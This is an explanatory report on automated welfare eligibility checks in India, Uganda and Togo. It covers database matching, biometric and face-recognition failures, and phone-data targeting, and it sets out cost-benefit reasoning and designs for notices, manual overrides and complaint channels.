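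At its early pace, the state would have finished before the end of 2022, but in January 2024 its latest published figures were still from July 2022. Masood, citing the state's submission to the Supreme Court, told South First (*Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, 2024) that a million people had reapplied. Parasa (2024) cites a December 2023 newspaper report that only about 983 cards had been restored. It is unclear whether that figure covers the whole state or only Medchal district, where the state had cancelled 95,040 cards.

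Even people who won in court could wait a long time for food. Maher Bee, whose husband cannot drive because polio paralysed his left leg, was also denied a ration card over a car the family did not own. In November 2023 the High Court found her eligible, but only from the next time the state issued cards. The state began distributing about 561,000 new cards in July 2025, according to The News Minute's *Telangana CM launches distribution of new ration cards*.

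The system still seems to be in use. In January 2024 the state was applying it to new applications, though *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* describes officials also visiting applicants at home to look for vehicles and check electricity bills. In May 2026 the chief minister ordered a "unified card" for every citizen, with an AI-based profile of the benefits each one receives, according to News On AIR's *Telangana CM orders officials to create “one stop multi purpose Unified Card* (2026). That July, ASEEM and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, petitioned the government to stop using Samagra Vedika until a law governs it and to carry out the Supreme Court's order, according to South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026). This suggests that the verification was unfinished more than four years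 after the court ordered it.

### The state's defence

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's IT department, told South First in 2024 that the algorithm filtered out up to 95 per cent of spurious applications, compared with 84 per cent before. He said that staff personally verified genuine claimants it missed, and that reporters had found a single wrongly excluded applicant. He told those reporters that the old home visits had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption.

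The state's own staff had approved 15,471 applications 18 months earlier, so the single case cannot be the full count. The 95 per cent figure is the share of ineligible households that the system catches, and it does not measure how many eligible households the system flags. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 households are ineligible, and the system catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the other 90,000. It would flag 9,500 households correctly and 4,500 wrongly, so almost a third of its flags would be mistakes.

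The state has said that it links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in under 5 per cent of cases. Across 690,000 cancellations, that rate would still allow for more than 30,000 errors.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *c* be the cost of a check, *p* the chance that a flag is wrong and *L* the loss to a household that is wrongly cut off. Cutting without a check causes an average loss of *p* × *L* per flag. If a check reliably finds the mistake, it is worth making whenever

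c < p × L

In 2025 Telangana promised each person six kilograms of free rice a month. At the market price of about 40 rupees a kilogram, a family of four would lose 960 rupees a month if cut off. If a visit costs 400 rupees and 8 per cent of flags are wrong, close to the rate among Telangana's processed applications, a check is worthwhile when *L* exceeds 5,000 rupees. That is a little over five months of rice, and Bee had gone without for more than seven years.

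Cutting off support before checking 10,000 flagged households harms 800 of them. If each goes a year without rice, together they lose 9.2 million rupees. Visiting all 10,000 would cost 4 million rupees, but it would take 40,000 hours, or 13 months for the invented agency's 20 officers.

An agency rarely knows *p* in advance, but can estimate it by visiting 300 flagged households chosen at random, which would take those officers less than two weeks. If 24 of the flags are wrong, the true rate is probably between 5 and 11 per cent. In Haryana, 70 per cent of the pensions the state halted belonged to eligible people. At that rate, a 400-rupee check pays for itself if each wrongful halt it prevents would have caused a loss of at least 571 rupees, about a fifth of one month's pension there.

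### Between cutting first and visiting everyone

An agency can send a notice and wait for a reply before it acts. Telangana had phone numbers, and the shopkeepers who told families that their cards no longer worked could have handed out warnings beforehand. If officials had sent Bee the car's registration number before they refused her new application in 2021, she could have challenged the match while they were still deciding. But some people will never see the notice or will be unable to answer it, so the lack of a reply is poor evidence that a flag is right.

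The agency can also limit its visits to weak matches. Two records that share a name, birth date, phone number and father's name probably belong to the same person, but two that share only part of a name may not. Even a high-scoring match can be wrong, because a mistyped identity number can match a stranger's record perfectly.

Some flags are weak evidence about eligibility. *Modernisation of Public Distribution System* (Joseph, 2026) summarises a parliamentary committee's report on rations across India, where officials have identified 29.1 million suspect beneficiaries. About 22 million of these entries are inactive cards. The committee noted that fingerprint checks often fail for old people and manual labourers, so a card may be inactive because its holder cannot use it. It recommended verification drives with deadlines. The Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution leaves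 removals to the states and has advised them to verify cases properly, including in the field.

The table compares these approaches for the 10,000 households. It assumes that 3,000 of the flags are weak matches and that these include 600 of the 800 errors. It also assumes that half of the wrongly flagged households and a tenth of the rightly flagged ones reply to a notice. If support stops at once, 10 per cent of the wrongly flagged and 5 per cent of the others are assumed to appeal. The last assumption is that a visit takes four hours and always shows whether the flag is correct.

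| Order of work | Visits | Time for 20 officers | Wrongly flagged households left without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut everyone off, visit those who appeal | 540 | 0.7 months | 720 |
| Send notices, visit those who reply | 1,320 | 1.8 months | 400 |
| Visit weak matches, cut off the rest | 3,000 | 4 months | 200 |
| Send notices, visit weak matches and anyone else who replies | 3,780 | 5 months | 100 |
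| Visit everyone before cutting | 10,000 | 13 months | 0 |

The notices help only if support continues until an officer has looked at the reply. Otherwise the family goes without support while it waits, and the agency has little reason to shorten the wait. A time limit would give the agency a reason to check sooner. If an officer has not checked a flag within, say, 90 days, the flag lapses and support continues. The software would raise the same flag again the next morning, so a lapsed flag should return only with new evidence. The 20 officers can make 2,250 visits in 90 days, so an agency with that limit would have to send them flags in batches. It would also need a record of each visit, because officers short of time might otherwise confirm flags without visiting just before the deadline.

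### The cost of paying people who do not qualify

Checking cases first lets some ineligible households keep drawing support for longer, and there can be many of them. India's state auditor, the CAG, compared Telangana's pension list with a household survey in *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme* and found that 16 per cent of the pension households were ineligible according to the survey. This finding also comes from matching databases, so survey errors may account for some of it.

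The check-first rule can take in this cost. If *D* is what an ineligible household draws while it waits for a check, the check is worthwhile when

c + (1 − p) × D < p × L

If the invented agency visits all 10,000 households in turn, the average wait is 6.7 months and *D* is about 6,400 rupees. Visiting everyone first is worthwhile only if a wrongful cut would last almost seven years or longer. For the weak matches alone, where a fifth of the flags are wrong and the average wait is two months, visiting first is worthwhile if a wrongful cut would last more than ten months. These calculations count a rupee lost by the treasury the same as a rupee lost by a hungry family. Giving the family's rupee three times the weight would reduce both periods to a third.

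Most of the extra cost comes from the wait. Eighty officers would work the same 40,000 hours as twenty and earn the same total wages, but finish in just over three months. Since 92 per cent of the flags are right, each 400-rupee visit saves an average of 883 rupees a month in rice. The worry about fraud is therefore a good reason to hire temporary staff to make the visits, if the agency can find and train them.

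Some fraud can be stopped without making a decision about the family. The chairman of Telangana's civil supplies corporation defended cancelling unused cards by saying that dealers steal the uncollected rice and sell it. The state could stop sending that rice to the shop and leave the card valid until someone checks on the family.

Ranjan's point about corruption is harder to answer, because a visitor can ask for a bribe. An agency can limit this risk by having the visitor only record facts and photograph the house and any vehicle, while someone the family never meets makes the decision.

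## When an identity check fails and there is no decision to appeal

Renu, a 26-year-old mother in a village in Jharkhand, in eastern India, has no official decision to dispute, unlike Bismillah Bee, whose ration card Telangana cancelled. Ten weeks after Renu gave birth in August 2025, she stopped receiving the food packets that India gives to nursing mothers, because software could not match her face to a photograph taken when she was 18. Rizwan (2026) reports in *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* that she still goes to the centre that hands out the food. Nobody disputes that she is a nursing mother, but staff there tell her that her name is not on the list and that she must fix her identity record.

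### How people drop out without a refusal

To collect these packets, a woman needs an Aadhaar number, a mobile number linked to it, the one-time password sent to that phone, and a face that resembles her Aadhaar photograph. The check can fail on any of these even if she is eligible. Renu's linked phone is with her husband, who works on a building site in Delhi. Savitri, a worker in a tribal district of Andhra Pradesh, travels up to three kilometres to find a signal, according to Della Lena and Crispino's *In Andhra's tribal Anganwadis, digital apps are adding to workers' burdens*. The seven staff they interviewed said that some eligible women stop coming after repeated failures.

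Children can drop out too. Pulitzer Center's *India's Facial Recognition Drive On Hungry Children Is Erasing Them* (2026) describes Ruhi, a four-year-old born in a private hospital whose birth certificate the government does not recognise. Without a valid certificate she cannot get an Aadhaar number, and she cannot use her mother's because the software no longer recognises her mother's face.

A low failure rate can still mean serious harm. Suppose 2 per cent of people fail the check each month and lose that month's food. If the failures are random, about 22 per cent of people will miss at least one month's food in a year (1 − 0.98¹²). If the same people fail every time, 2 per cent will go the whole year without food. The monthly rate is the same in both cases, so an agency has to track individuals to tell them apart.

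An appeal needs a decision with a date, a reason and an official who made it. A woman whose scan fails has only a message on a worker's phone. The worker cannot change the result, the ministry that pays for the food does not keep the identity record, and the authority that keeps the record does not hand out food. SFLC.in's *Examining the legality of deploying facial recognition technologies in social welfare contexts* notes that the rules of the nutrition scheme do not provide for failed checks or for an adequate way to complain about them. The appeal statistics will also look good because they leave these people out.

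### The fingerprint experiment in Jharkhand

Jharkhand's ration shops sell heavily subsidised grain to poor households. In 2016 the state began giving the shops machines that check a customer's fingerprint against Aadhaar. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, measured the effect with a randomised experiment in 132 sub-districts with about 15 million recipients. Shops in 87 randomly chosen sub-districts switched to fingerprint checks first, and the other 45 kept the old system for the time being. The economists compared the grain the government sent to the shops with what just under 4,000 sampled households said they had received, and counted the difference as leakage, which is mostly theft.

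The fingerprint checks alone did not reduce theft. The state still sent each shop its full quota, whatever the machine recorded, so a dealer who had been selling grain on the side could continue. A fingerprint also proves only that the customer came to the shop, and the dealer can still give her less grain than he records.

The average household received as much grain as before but spent about 17 per cent more on collecting it, counting travel, time and wasted trips. The households that lost food were mainly those with no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card when the experiment began, just under a quarter of the total. They received about 10 per cent less.

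In July 2017 the state began subtracting from each shop's next delivery whatever grain the machines' records showed as unsold. Theft then fell sharply, but so did the amount households received. Between a fifth and a third of the grain the government saved came out of their rations. Shops that had used the machines longest had almost a year's unsold stock on paper, but many dealers no longer had the grain and passed the shortage on to their customers. After a few months of complaints, the state suspended the deductions. Over the whole reform, between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to their rations at some point.

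The state introduced the deductions everywhere at once, so the estimate of their effect compares the months before and after, without a control group. The economist Jean Drèze and colleagues objected in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, that public summaries of the research gave the impression of experimental evidence that fingerprint checks had reduced theft. They are right that this evidence was not experimental, but theft fell so soon after the deductions began that the deductions are the most likely cause. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute most of the harm to the way the state managed the change, which suggests that a state could keep much of the reduction in theft while causing less hunger.

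### Uganda's identity card and the old-age grant

Uganda pays people aged 80 and over a grant of 25,000 shillings (about $7) a month and uses the national identity card to check their age. The National Identification and Registration Authority (NIRA) issues the card, and the Ministry of Gender, Labour and Social Development pays the grant.

*Chased Away and Left to Die* (2021) is the main study of who loses out. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University wrote it with two Ugandan organisations, the Initiative for Social and Economic Rights (ISER) and Unwanted Witness. Over seven months, they interviewed people without valid cards, health and welfare workers, and officials. They concluded that up to a third of Ugandan adults had no card, and that older people and women suffered most. Some clinics turned away women and children without cards. The interviews cannot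 show how many people lost a grant because of the card, but they show how it happens. For many older people the grant is their only income, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights gateway or gatekeeper*.

ISER, Unwanted Witness and a health organisation sued the government on 25 April 2022. Biometric Update's *Civil society coalition sues Ugandan government alleging digital ID exclusion* reports that they wanted the court to make the government accept other proof of identity for health care and the grant. The government's lawyers denied that the card excluded anyone, according to Biometric Update's *Ugandan digital ID on trial*. Three digital rights groups asked to join the case as outside experts, and the High Court of Uganda did not rule on that request until March 2023.

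The online essay *The Ghost in the Machine* says that the court ruled on 10 June 2025 and left the system unchanged. Its case number differs from the one in the court's papers, so its account needs confirming. The card was still compulsory in September 2026, when ISER's *Centre Human Rights in Uganda's Digital National Identification System* (2026) again asked the government to accept alternatives.

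A month later the head of the grant programme, Steven Kasaija, said his office had received 43,000 complaints from eligible people whose cards showed the wrong age. allAfrica's *43,000 Elderly Ugandans Locked Out of Sage Benefits Over National ID Errors* (2026) quotes him describing a woman whose card gives her age as 70 although her son is 80. Many people could not remember their birth dates when they first registered and gave ages far too low.

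The official in charge of the grant accepts that these people qualify, but they still do not get it. An appeal to the ministry would change nothing while it treats NIRA's record as final. NIRA can charge up to 200,000 shillings for a correction, or eight months of the grant. If the correction requires a legal declaration and publication in the official gazette, the cost can approach a million shillings, or more than three years of the grant. The ministry has asked Parliament to intervene.

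The grant reaches about 318,000 people, and Kasaija also named inadequate funding as a limit on its reach. Paying all 43,000 complainants would cost 12.9 billion shillings a year, about $3.7 million. The government may not be able to find that money. If it can't, it should say so and decide openly who waits, instead of making people with wrong birth dates wait, as it does now.

### Face recognition for food in India

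The nutrition programme that dropped Renu serves children under six, pregnant women and nursing mothers through 1.4 million village centres called anganwadis. Since July 2025 the government has required a face match before a woman can take food home. The worker photographs her with the Poshan Tracker app, which compares the picture with her Aadhaar photograph. A Google tool in the app finds the face in the picture, but Google says the tool cannot identify anyone. Another system does the matching, and the government has not disclosed what it is or whether anyone tested it on pregnant women, whose faces often change.

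By the end of 2025, 27.9 million of 47.3 million eligible people had received food through face matching, according to government figures that Rizwan cites. That is 59 per cent, although she gives the share as 52.7 per cent. Face matching does not explain the whole gap, because many centres in Jharkhand had received no food supplies for two months.

By June 2026 the results seemed much better. South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that 97.87 per cent of recipients had passed, leaving 932,322 people unmatched. Two members of parliament asked how many people had received their food late or not at all because of failed checks. The ministry repeated the match rate but did not give that number.

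Removing the people who fail also raises the match rate. Workers told Rizwan that supervisors pressed them to show "100% FRS completion" (face recognition) on the government dashboard, and often told them to delete three or four women per centre who kept failing. If 4 of the 40 women on a centre's list fail, deleting them raises the rate from 90 to 100 per cent without anyone receiving more food. The government's count of eligible people fell from 47.3 million to 43.7 million between December and June. The two counts may cover different groups, so this does not prove mass deletion, but the ministry could settle the matter by publishing how many names it removed and why.

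One supervisor's message warned that the centre would soon receive food only for those who had passed the face check. This would have the same effect as the Jharkhand stock deduction, because a worker who fed somebody the app had rejected would run short.

India's Supreme Court held in 2018 that agencies cannot deny welfare benefits because of authentication failures, and the Bombay High Court ordered the distribution of grain regardless of problems with Aadhaar links. These rulings give a woman a strong case if she can get to court, but they do not help her at the centre, where the worker has no way to enter an exception. Preeti, a woman in Bihar who went without food packets for four months of her pregnancy, did not know where to complain. She and the other excluded women Rizwan interviewed had never heard of the ministry's helpline.

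### What strict checks achieve

Governments have good reasons to check identity. Dealers and officials can invent recipients, or collect food for people who have died or moved away, and paper registers make this hard to detect. India's Press Information Bureau says that the nutrition programme had no way to authenticate recipients before the app, and that Aadhaar checks remove "ghost entries". A reliable record can also protect a recipient when a dealer claims she has already collected her food. In Jharkhand, about a fifth of the rations' value was going missing before the reform, and the theft fell once the state used its records to hold dealers to account.

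The argument is weaker for the nutrition programme, since the ministry has published no figures on how much fraud face matching has prevented. Turning people away would also save little, because even if all 932,322 unmatched people were fake, their rations would make up only 2.13 per cent of the total. Fraud might grow if everyone knew that a failed check had no consequences, so the programme would need a way to detect abuse of the exceptions.

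### Manual override with a log

Until July 2025, a worker could skip the face scan. Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women's nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion* reports that the ministry removed the option and told workers to reinstall the app. Restoring the option would take almost no staff. The worker would hand over the food and enter the reason and a phone number, perhaps a neighbour's. The app would record the time and the failed attempts.

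Some workers already make exceptions without recording them. Shyamla Devi, who runs the centre that Ruhi attends, feeds 42 children on an allocation for 30. If she kept a log, her superiors would see that 12 more children need food.

A dishonest worker or shopkeeper could enter overrides for people who never came and sell their food. These entries tend to leave traces, such as overrides with no failed scan before them, a burst on the last day of the month, or a rate far above that of nearby shops on the same phone network. If 1,000 ration shops each serve 300 households and shopkeepers override 3 per cent of checks, there are 9,000 overrides a month, too many to investigate. One clerk could pick the 50 shops with the strangest patterns and phone six of the overridden households from each, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes a call. If a third of a shop's overrides are false, six calls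 have a better than 90 per cent chance of reaching at least one household with a false override.

A single national limit on overrides would be a mistake. In June 2026 the match rate was 99.94 per cent in Karnataka but 74.99 per cent in mountainous Arunachal Pradesh, where the same limit would leave many people hungry. An empty override log from a place with a poor network also deserves a call, because the worker may be sending people home.

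### Alternative documents and people who can vouch

In February 2026 the Indian government began letting pregnant women and nursing mothers register with a voter card, bank passbook, passport or ration card. A supervisor must approve the document before the woman's name goes on the list, and Rizwan reports that she still needs a face scan. The change helps a woman with no usable Aadhaar number but does little for one whose face has changed. Waiting for a supervisor can also delay registration. The centre could give the woman food while the supervisor checks her document, and the approval could take effect automatically after, say, 14 days.

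People may forge alternative documents, or register twice using two different ones. Software can help by searching for the same document number, phone or bank account under two names. A person should check each match before anyone loses food, because Telangana's software confused two men with similar names.

Documents are less useful for proving age in Uganda, where many older people never had a birth certificate. Their relatives' records may help. If a woman's card gives her age as 70 and her son's gives his as 80, at least one of the cards is wrong, and an official can see this without leaving the office. A neighbour, religious leader or local health worker who has known her for decades could also vouch for her, giving their own name and signature.

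Vouchers can sell their signatures or favour their relatives, and may refuse to help someone unpopular. In Kenya's earlier insurance subsidy, local politicians influenced the lists that village elders helped to draw up. An agency can count how many people each voucher has supported and visit a few of those people, starting with the vouchers who have signed most often. Applicants should be able to choose among several vouchers, so that no one village leader can block them.

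A similar arrangement lets someone else collect on a recipient's behalf. The Indian app now lets a woman who cannot travel nominate another person. The nominee might keep the food, so one name or phone number attached to many women is a reason to call those women. This arrangement still takes some staff time. allAfrica's *Over 3,000 Elderly Persons Benefit From Sage in Kayunga* (2026) lists delays in changing a recipient's caregiver among the problems in Kayunga, a district of Uganda where 3,056 older people receive the grant.

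### Correcting the identity record

An override solves the problem for this month, but the same check will fail again until somebody corrects the record. NIRA has only 201 staff who serve the public directly. They also have about 5.4 million printed cards that nobody has collected, according to The Independent Uganda's *NIRA staffing crisis leaves millions of IDs gathering dust* (2026), and 10 million Ugandans are still unregistered. If the 201 staff shared the 43,000 grant complaints equally, each would have 214, or about six weeks' work at an hour per complaint. They could not do it all at once, but they could clear the backlog within a year or so. The government could waive the fee for these cases immediately.

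A local clerk could correct a misspelt name or an old phone number on the spot, because neither affects what a person is entitled to. Correcting a birth date so that someone passes the age limit is different, because people have a reason to lie about it and clerks have a chance to ask for bribes. A second official should approve those changes, and the system should keep the old and new dates, the evidence and both officials' names. If people are buying birth dates, an unusual number of corrected ages will be exactly 80 or 81, and many of them will probably come from the same few clerks.

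The correction also has to reach the agency that pays, which Ram Chander's in Haryana did not. The World Bank's *Grievance redress*, which gives guidance on identity systems, recommends setting and publicising time limits for resolving complaints, and spelling out who does what when several organisations are involved. It cites the World Food Programme, the United Nations food agency, which prints a free phone number on its recipients' cards in Somalia and has 70 to 80 field monitors who can follow up complaints. The programme found it harder to follow up complaints than to get people to report problems.

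### Making the agency bear the cost of a failed check

At present, when a check fails, the agency keeps the ration and the recipient goes without it, so nobody with the power to improve the check has much reason to do so. The agency could reverse this with a rule that the recipient is owed the ration if the check fails twice, unless an official can show that she is not entitled to it. The shop or centre would receive replacement stock for logged overrides, which was not guaranteed under Jharkhand's deductions. If someone still went home without food, the agency would owe her the missed rations.

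The agency would also have to stop removing people from the list because a scan failed. Only a named official could remove someone, and the official would have to give a reason. The person removed would then have a decision to appeal.

Some people would take advantage of the rule. A recipient might press the wrong finger on purpose to collect at two shops, and a shopkeeper might unplug the machine. The log would show one person with overrides in two places, or a shop that was offline while its neighbours were connected. The agency could also cheat, by recording people as absent or deleting them for other reasons. An auditor can detect this by listing everyone whose check failed and counting how many were removed from the rolls in the next three months.

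Such a rule would be stronger in law than in an app's settings, which a ministry can change overnight. India had a chance to pass one in June 2026, when the government published a draft amendment to its food security law. The draft changes how much grain the poorest families receive but does not address biometric failures, according to Shagun, in *India's poorest ration-card holders may see cereal quota tied to family size*.

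## Telling people why they were refused and giving them a way to reply

Even when an official makes the decision and it can be appealed, the person affected can answer it only if she knows which fact it was based on. Bismillah Bee, for example, could not dispute her family's record, which listed a car, until a charity traced the car's registration number.

### What to put in a notice

A usable notice gives the decision, the fact it turned on and the record that fact came from. It explains what would change the result, and gives a place to reply and a deadline. Suppose a woman who has applied for a ration card receives this message:

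> Application 4471 rejected. Reason: ineligible.

She can't tell whether the office is wrong about her income, her household or her name, so she has to travel there and ask. An official with the same file could have written:

> We have refused your application for a ration card (no. 4471). The transport department's register lists a white car, number AB 1234, under a name like your husband's. Families who own a car do not qualify. If the car is not his, or he has sold it, tell us. We will check the register ourselves, and you do not have to prove anything. You can reply at your ration shop or call our free number until 30 June. Someone else may speak for you, and nobody may charge you for replying. We will answer by 31 July. If we have not answered by then, you will get the card until we do.

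The registration number identifies the car without giving her a stranger's name and address. Staff would not have to write each notice by hand, because the matching software already holds the register, the entry and the rule. If the software can't supply these, the agency has no evidence to show her.

A shorter version fits into one text message: "Ration card refused: records show you own car AB1234. Not yours? Call 1800 000 000 (free) or tell your ration shop by 30 June. Ref 4471". This message has 135 characters. A single text can hold 160 in the Latin alphabet but only 70 in Hindi or Telugu script.

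A text can also go to the wrong person. Renu's linked phone, for example, is with her husband in Delhi. The shop should therefore give her a printed copy, and the deadline should run from the day she gets it. The copy should be in an envelope so that neighbours can't read it. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, found that most recipients it interviewed worried less about the government seeing their data than about neighbours learning how poor they were.

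People who receive less than they expected also need to see how the amount was calculated. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a study of food benefits in the United States, describes applicants who were given vague reasons for refusal and could not fix the problem. Others were granted a benefit but could not check the amount. One participant said caseworkers disagreed about whether a loan from a relative counted as income.

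An explanation may not help people much without evidence of how the system treated them. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries, of which 120 had ended. Of those, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had obtained at least some such evidence, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects selection, since the collection includes only disputes that reached a court, a regulator or a similar body. But challengers with partial evidence, such as the system's outputs, succeeded about as often as those with full access. An agency can therefore give people the entry that counted against them without first publishing its whole model.

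### Facts a person can dispute and scores she cannot

Some inputs are facts that she or an official can check. Others are true but misleading, and correcting the record will not help.

| Input | Can she dispute it? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle in her name | Yes | The agency looks up the registration number |
| A job record | Yes | The employer's name and dates, then a call to the employer |
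| An iron roof or a flush toilet | Yes, if she doesn't have one | A photograph or a visit |
| The weight the formula gives to a roof | Not usefully, on her own | Evidence of what the household really earns or spends |
| Which phone number is hers | Yes | The network's registration record |
| How often she calls, and from where | No, if the phone is hers | Questions about her household |

For a proxy means test, the notice should list the answers that raised the estimate most and ask whether any of them is wrong and whether the household has recently lost income. The second question gives people whose answers are all true, like the farmhand in Meru County, a way to appeal.

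Stewart proposes letting people change an input and see whether the result changes. A woman could then find out whether a disputed answer about her roof affects the result before she spends a day proving that the roof is thatch. But unlimited tests would reveal the formula. With 43 yes-or-no traits, anyone could work out every weight by running the form 44 times and changing one answer at a time. An agency that keeps its weights secret, as Kenya's does, could have an officer run the test only for the answer in dispute.

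### Togo's Novissi

In April 2020, Togo started Novissi, an emergency cash programme for informal workers who had lost their income in the pandemic lockdown. The government had no register of poor households, so it used the voter roll, which records occupations. Later that year it extended the programme to the rural poor with money from GiveDirectly. The partnership had paid 138,531 people by July 2021, according to *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer* (Debenedetti, 2021).

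Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, explain how the rural programme chose people. Software had estimated the wealth of each 2.4-kilometre square of the country from satellite images, and the government used these estimates to pick the 100 poorest cantons (Togo's smallest districts). The researchers then interviewed 8,915 phone users about their homes and possessions and matched the answers to their phone records. They used the records to calculate between 857 and 1,042 measures per subscriber, such as the number of contacts, the phone masts used, calls at night and mobile-money balances. A machine-learning model found the patterns that went with poverty and scored every subscriber. The programme had enough money for the poorest 29 per cent of registrants.

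The table shows the share of the truly poorest 29 per cent whom each method would have missed. The middle column covers phone users in the rural programme, and the last column covers a simulated national programme among households with an active phone.

| Method | Missed in the rural programme | Missed nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers first (Novissi's original rule) | 78% | 76% |
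| People who spend least on their phones | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| **Machine learning on phone records** | **53%** | **50%** |
| Ten-question household scorecard | – | 40% |
| Proxy means test | – | 37% |

The phone model was the best method available for the rural programme, but it missed more than half of the people it was meant to find. Household questions did better nationwide, although Togo could not ask everyone during the pandemic. The proxy means test's 37 per cent is a best case, because the researchers built and tested it on the same survey. The rural figures also use a proxy means test in place of measured spending, and that test accounts for about 48 per cent of the variation in spending. When the data were about 18 months old, the share of payments reaching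 the poorest fell by 10 to 14 per cent, which removed most of the advantage over choosing whole districts.

Many people never got a score from the model. In a survey from 2018 and 2019, half of rural adults but only a third of rural women owned a phone. Of the 245,454 subscribers who tried to register, 72 per cent succeeded, after four attempts on average. The model had no score for 27 per cent of registrations because the SIM card had no recent history. Gay points out in *Closing the COVID Accountability Gap* that people without a voter card could not register at all.

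People who registered received a text message saying "We will contact you if you are eligible." Those the model ranked as too wealthy heard nothing more. A woman in that position could not know whether the model had ranked her too high, her SIM had no history or her payment had gone missing. The programme published its general criteria, but its free phone line was for problems with registration and payment. GiveDirectly also sent a small team to find communities that the voter roll and phone data had missed. The 21,410 people who were paid later, in a lump sum from June 2021, had not been refused because of their score. They were the comparison group in an experiment, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials.

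An appeal against a score based on phone records has to bring in other evidence, because the recorded calls did happen. A registrant can say that her son uses the SIM, or that the voter roll has her in the wrong canton. If she has no such error to report, it would help to ask about her home. GiveDirectly's newer programme in Malawi already does this for people who have no phone or who refuse access to their records, and the same questions would work for appeals. Interviewing 10,000 refused registrants by phone for 20 minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or just over a month for 20 officers. Some people would lie, so officers would have to visit a few of those whose appeals succeeded.

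The programme would also need money to pay people whose appeals succeed. Novissi's budget covered a fixed number of people, and by the time an appeal succeeded the money might have gone to others. Holding back 5 per cent of the budget until the appeals are over would solve this, but some people would have to wait. Togo's next large scheme, a cash transfer for more than 700,000 vulnerable households, began in December 2025, according to Togo First's *Togo Begins Nationwide Cash Transfer Scheme for 700,000 Vulnerable Households* (2025).

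GiveDirectly has also tested how to explain phone scoring. It interviewed 67 recipients in Malawi and Kenya in 2024, and most needed several long explanations. Staff then tried a story in which John seems poorer than Mary because he buys little airtime and rarely calls, while she often phones people far away. People understood the story better than the plain facts. It helps someone decide whether to share her phone records, but a refused applicant also needs an explanation of her own case.

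### The Philippine complaint records

The largest body of evidence on how people complain comes from the Philippines, where the 4Ps programme pays cash to about four million poor families who send their children to school and health checks. *From Complaints to Opportunities* (Melad, 2023) analysed about 1.2 million complaints filed between 2014 and 2022, out of about 1.5 million since 2010.

Payment problems made up 46 per cent of the cases, and requests to join the programme 17 per cent. Appeals by families who wanted to be reinstated made up only 1.4 per cent, or about 17,000 in nine years. About 89 per cent of all complaints came in on forms, which people most likely handed to local staff, or were made at offices and help desks. The rest came by text, phone, email and social media, although these cost people less.

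Complaints fell from 106,530 in 2015 to 67,557 in 2016, then rose to 122,386 in 2017, although the number of families in the programme hardly changed. The computer system that recorded complaints had broken down in the second quarter of 2016 and stayed down for the rest of the year. An official who saw only the totals could have thought the programme was running better. Requests to join also nearly disappeared between 2016 and 2020, after the government stopped registering new families.

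The programme had 278 specialist complaint staff in 2022, or one for every 577 cases. Staff in one region had 3,372 cases each, because some 50,000 people there had asked for a new assessment of their poverty. Staff elsewhere had about 400 each, or one or two per working day. They could cope partly because another 8,500 local workers took in complaints and made the first checks alongside their other duties.

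Half of all cases closed within 12 days, but the median request to join took 33 days, and only 32 per cent of these requests met the official time limit. Closing a case did not mean that the family was admitted, because staff could mark a request as resolved once they had passed it to the office that runs the poverty survey. An earlier World Bank study that Melad cites found that a family might wait years for the next survey. The records also lack the outcome in about a third of all cases, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

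Melad also reviewed focus groups in which some families knew of only two ways to complain, on a form or at the desk on pay day. When the government moved families to cash cards, they no longer saw the desks. Neither the families nor local staff could easily look up what had happened to a case.

### Choosing where people can reply

An appeals system that relies on writing or phones may miss people who would complain face to face. Oxford Policy Management's *Review of, and Recommendations for, Grievance Mechanisms for Social Protection Programmes* (2012) drew on 44 group discussions and 111 interviews about four welfare programmes in Indonesia, with fieldwork in six communities. Most dissatisfied people had not complained, because they feared officials, expected no answer or did not want to seem ungrateful. They disliked complaint boxes and were afraid to put anything in writing. Some distrusted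 text messages and call centres because, as one group said, "it is not clear who is at the other end". Women preferred to talk to other women, such as a midwife. Phones have become more common since 2012, but people may well still fear officials.

In Malawi, village committees take cases to the district welfare office. *Complaints handling system improves social cash transfer operations* (Twea-Buliyani, 2024) describes how Nancy James took in two grandchildren after her daughter died in July 2022. For months she could not get them added to her file. A committee took up her case in late 2023, and her payments rose. People who fear the committee can call a free national number. UNICEF, which supports the system, published this account without saying how many cases the committees handle or win, so it shows only that the route can work.

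In Zimbabwe, welfare staff meet people without opening offices by travelling with the contractor who hands out the cash and running a help desk at each pay point, according to Ayliffe, Schjødt and Aslam (2018), in *Social Accountability in the Delivery of Social Protection*, guidance for Britain's former aid ministry, DFID. Donors paid for the staff's travel. If 300 people collect at one point and one in 20 has a problem, an officer who spends 15 minutes on each problem will finish in under four hours. Visiting the same 15 people at home would take 60 hours, at four hours a visit.

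The times in this table are planning assumptions for taking in a complaint and looking at the file. They exclude any field visit.

| Channel | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses | Officer's time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office desk | People who can travel and want to talk | Frail people and distant villages | 30 minutes |
| Pay-day desk | Everyone who still collects in person | People already cut off, unless staff invite them | 15 minutes, plus the journey |
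| Phone line | Anyone who can borrow a phone | People who distrust a stranger's voice | 10 minutes |
| Text message | Phone owners who can write | People who cannot read, or share a phone | 5 minutes, often plus a call back |
| App | Smartphone owners | Most of the poorest | 5 minutes |
| Complaint box | The few who will write and sign | Nearly everyone else | Little, because few people use it |
| Village committee | People who trust its members | People its members dislike | 20 minutes, once volunteers have gathered the papers |
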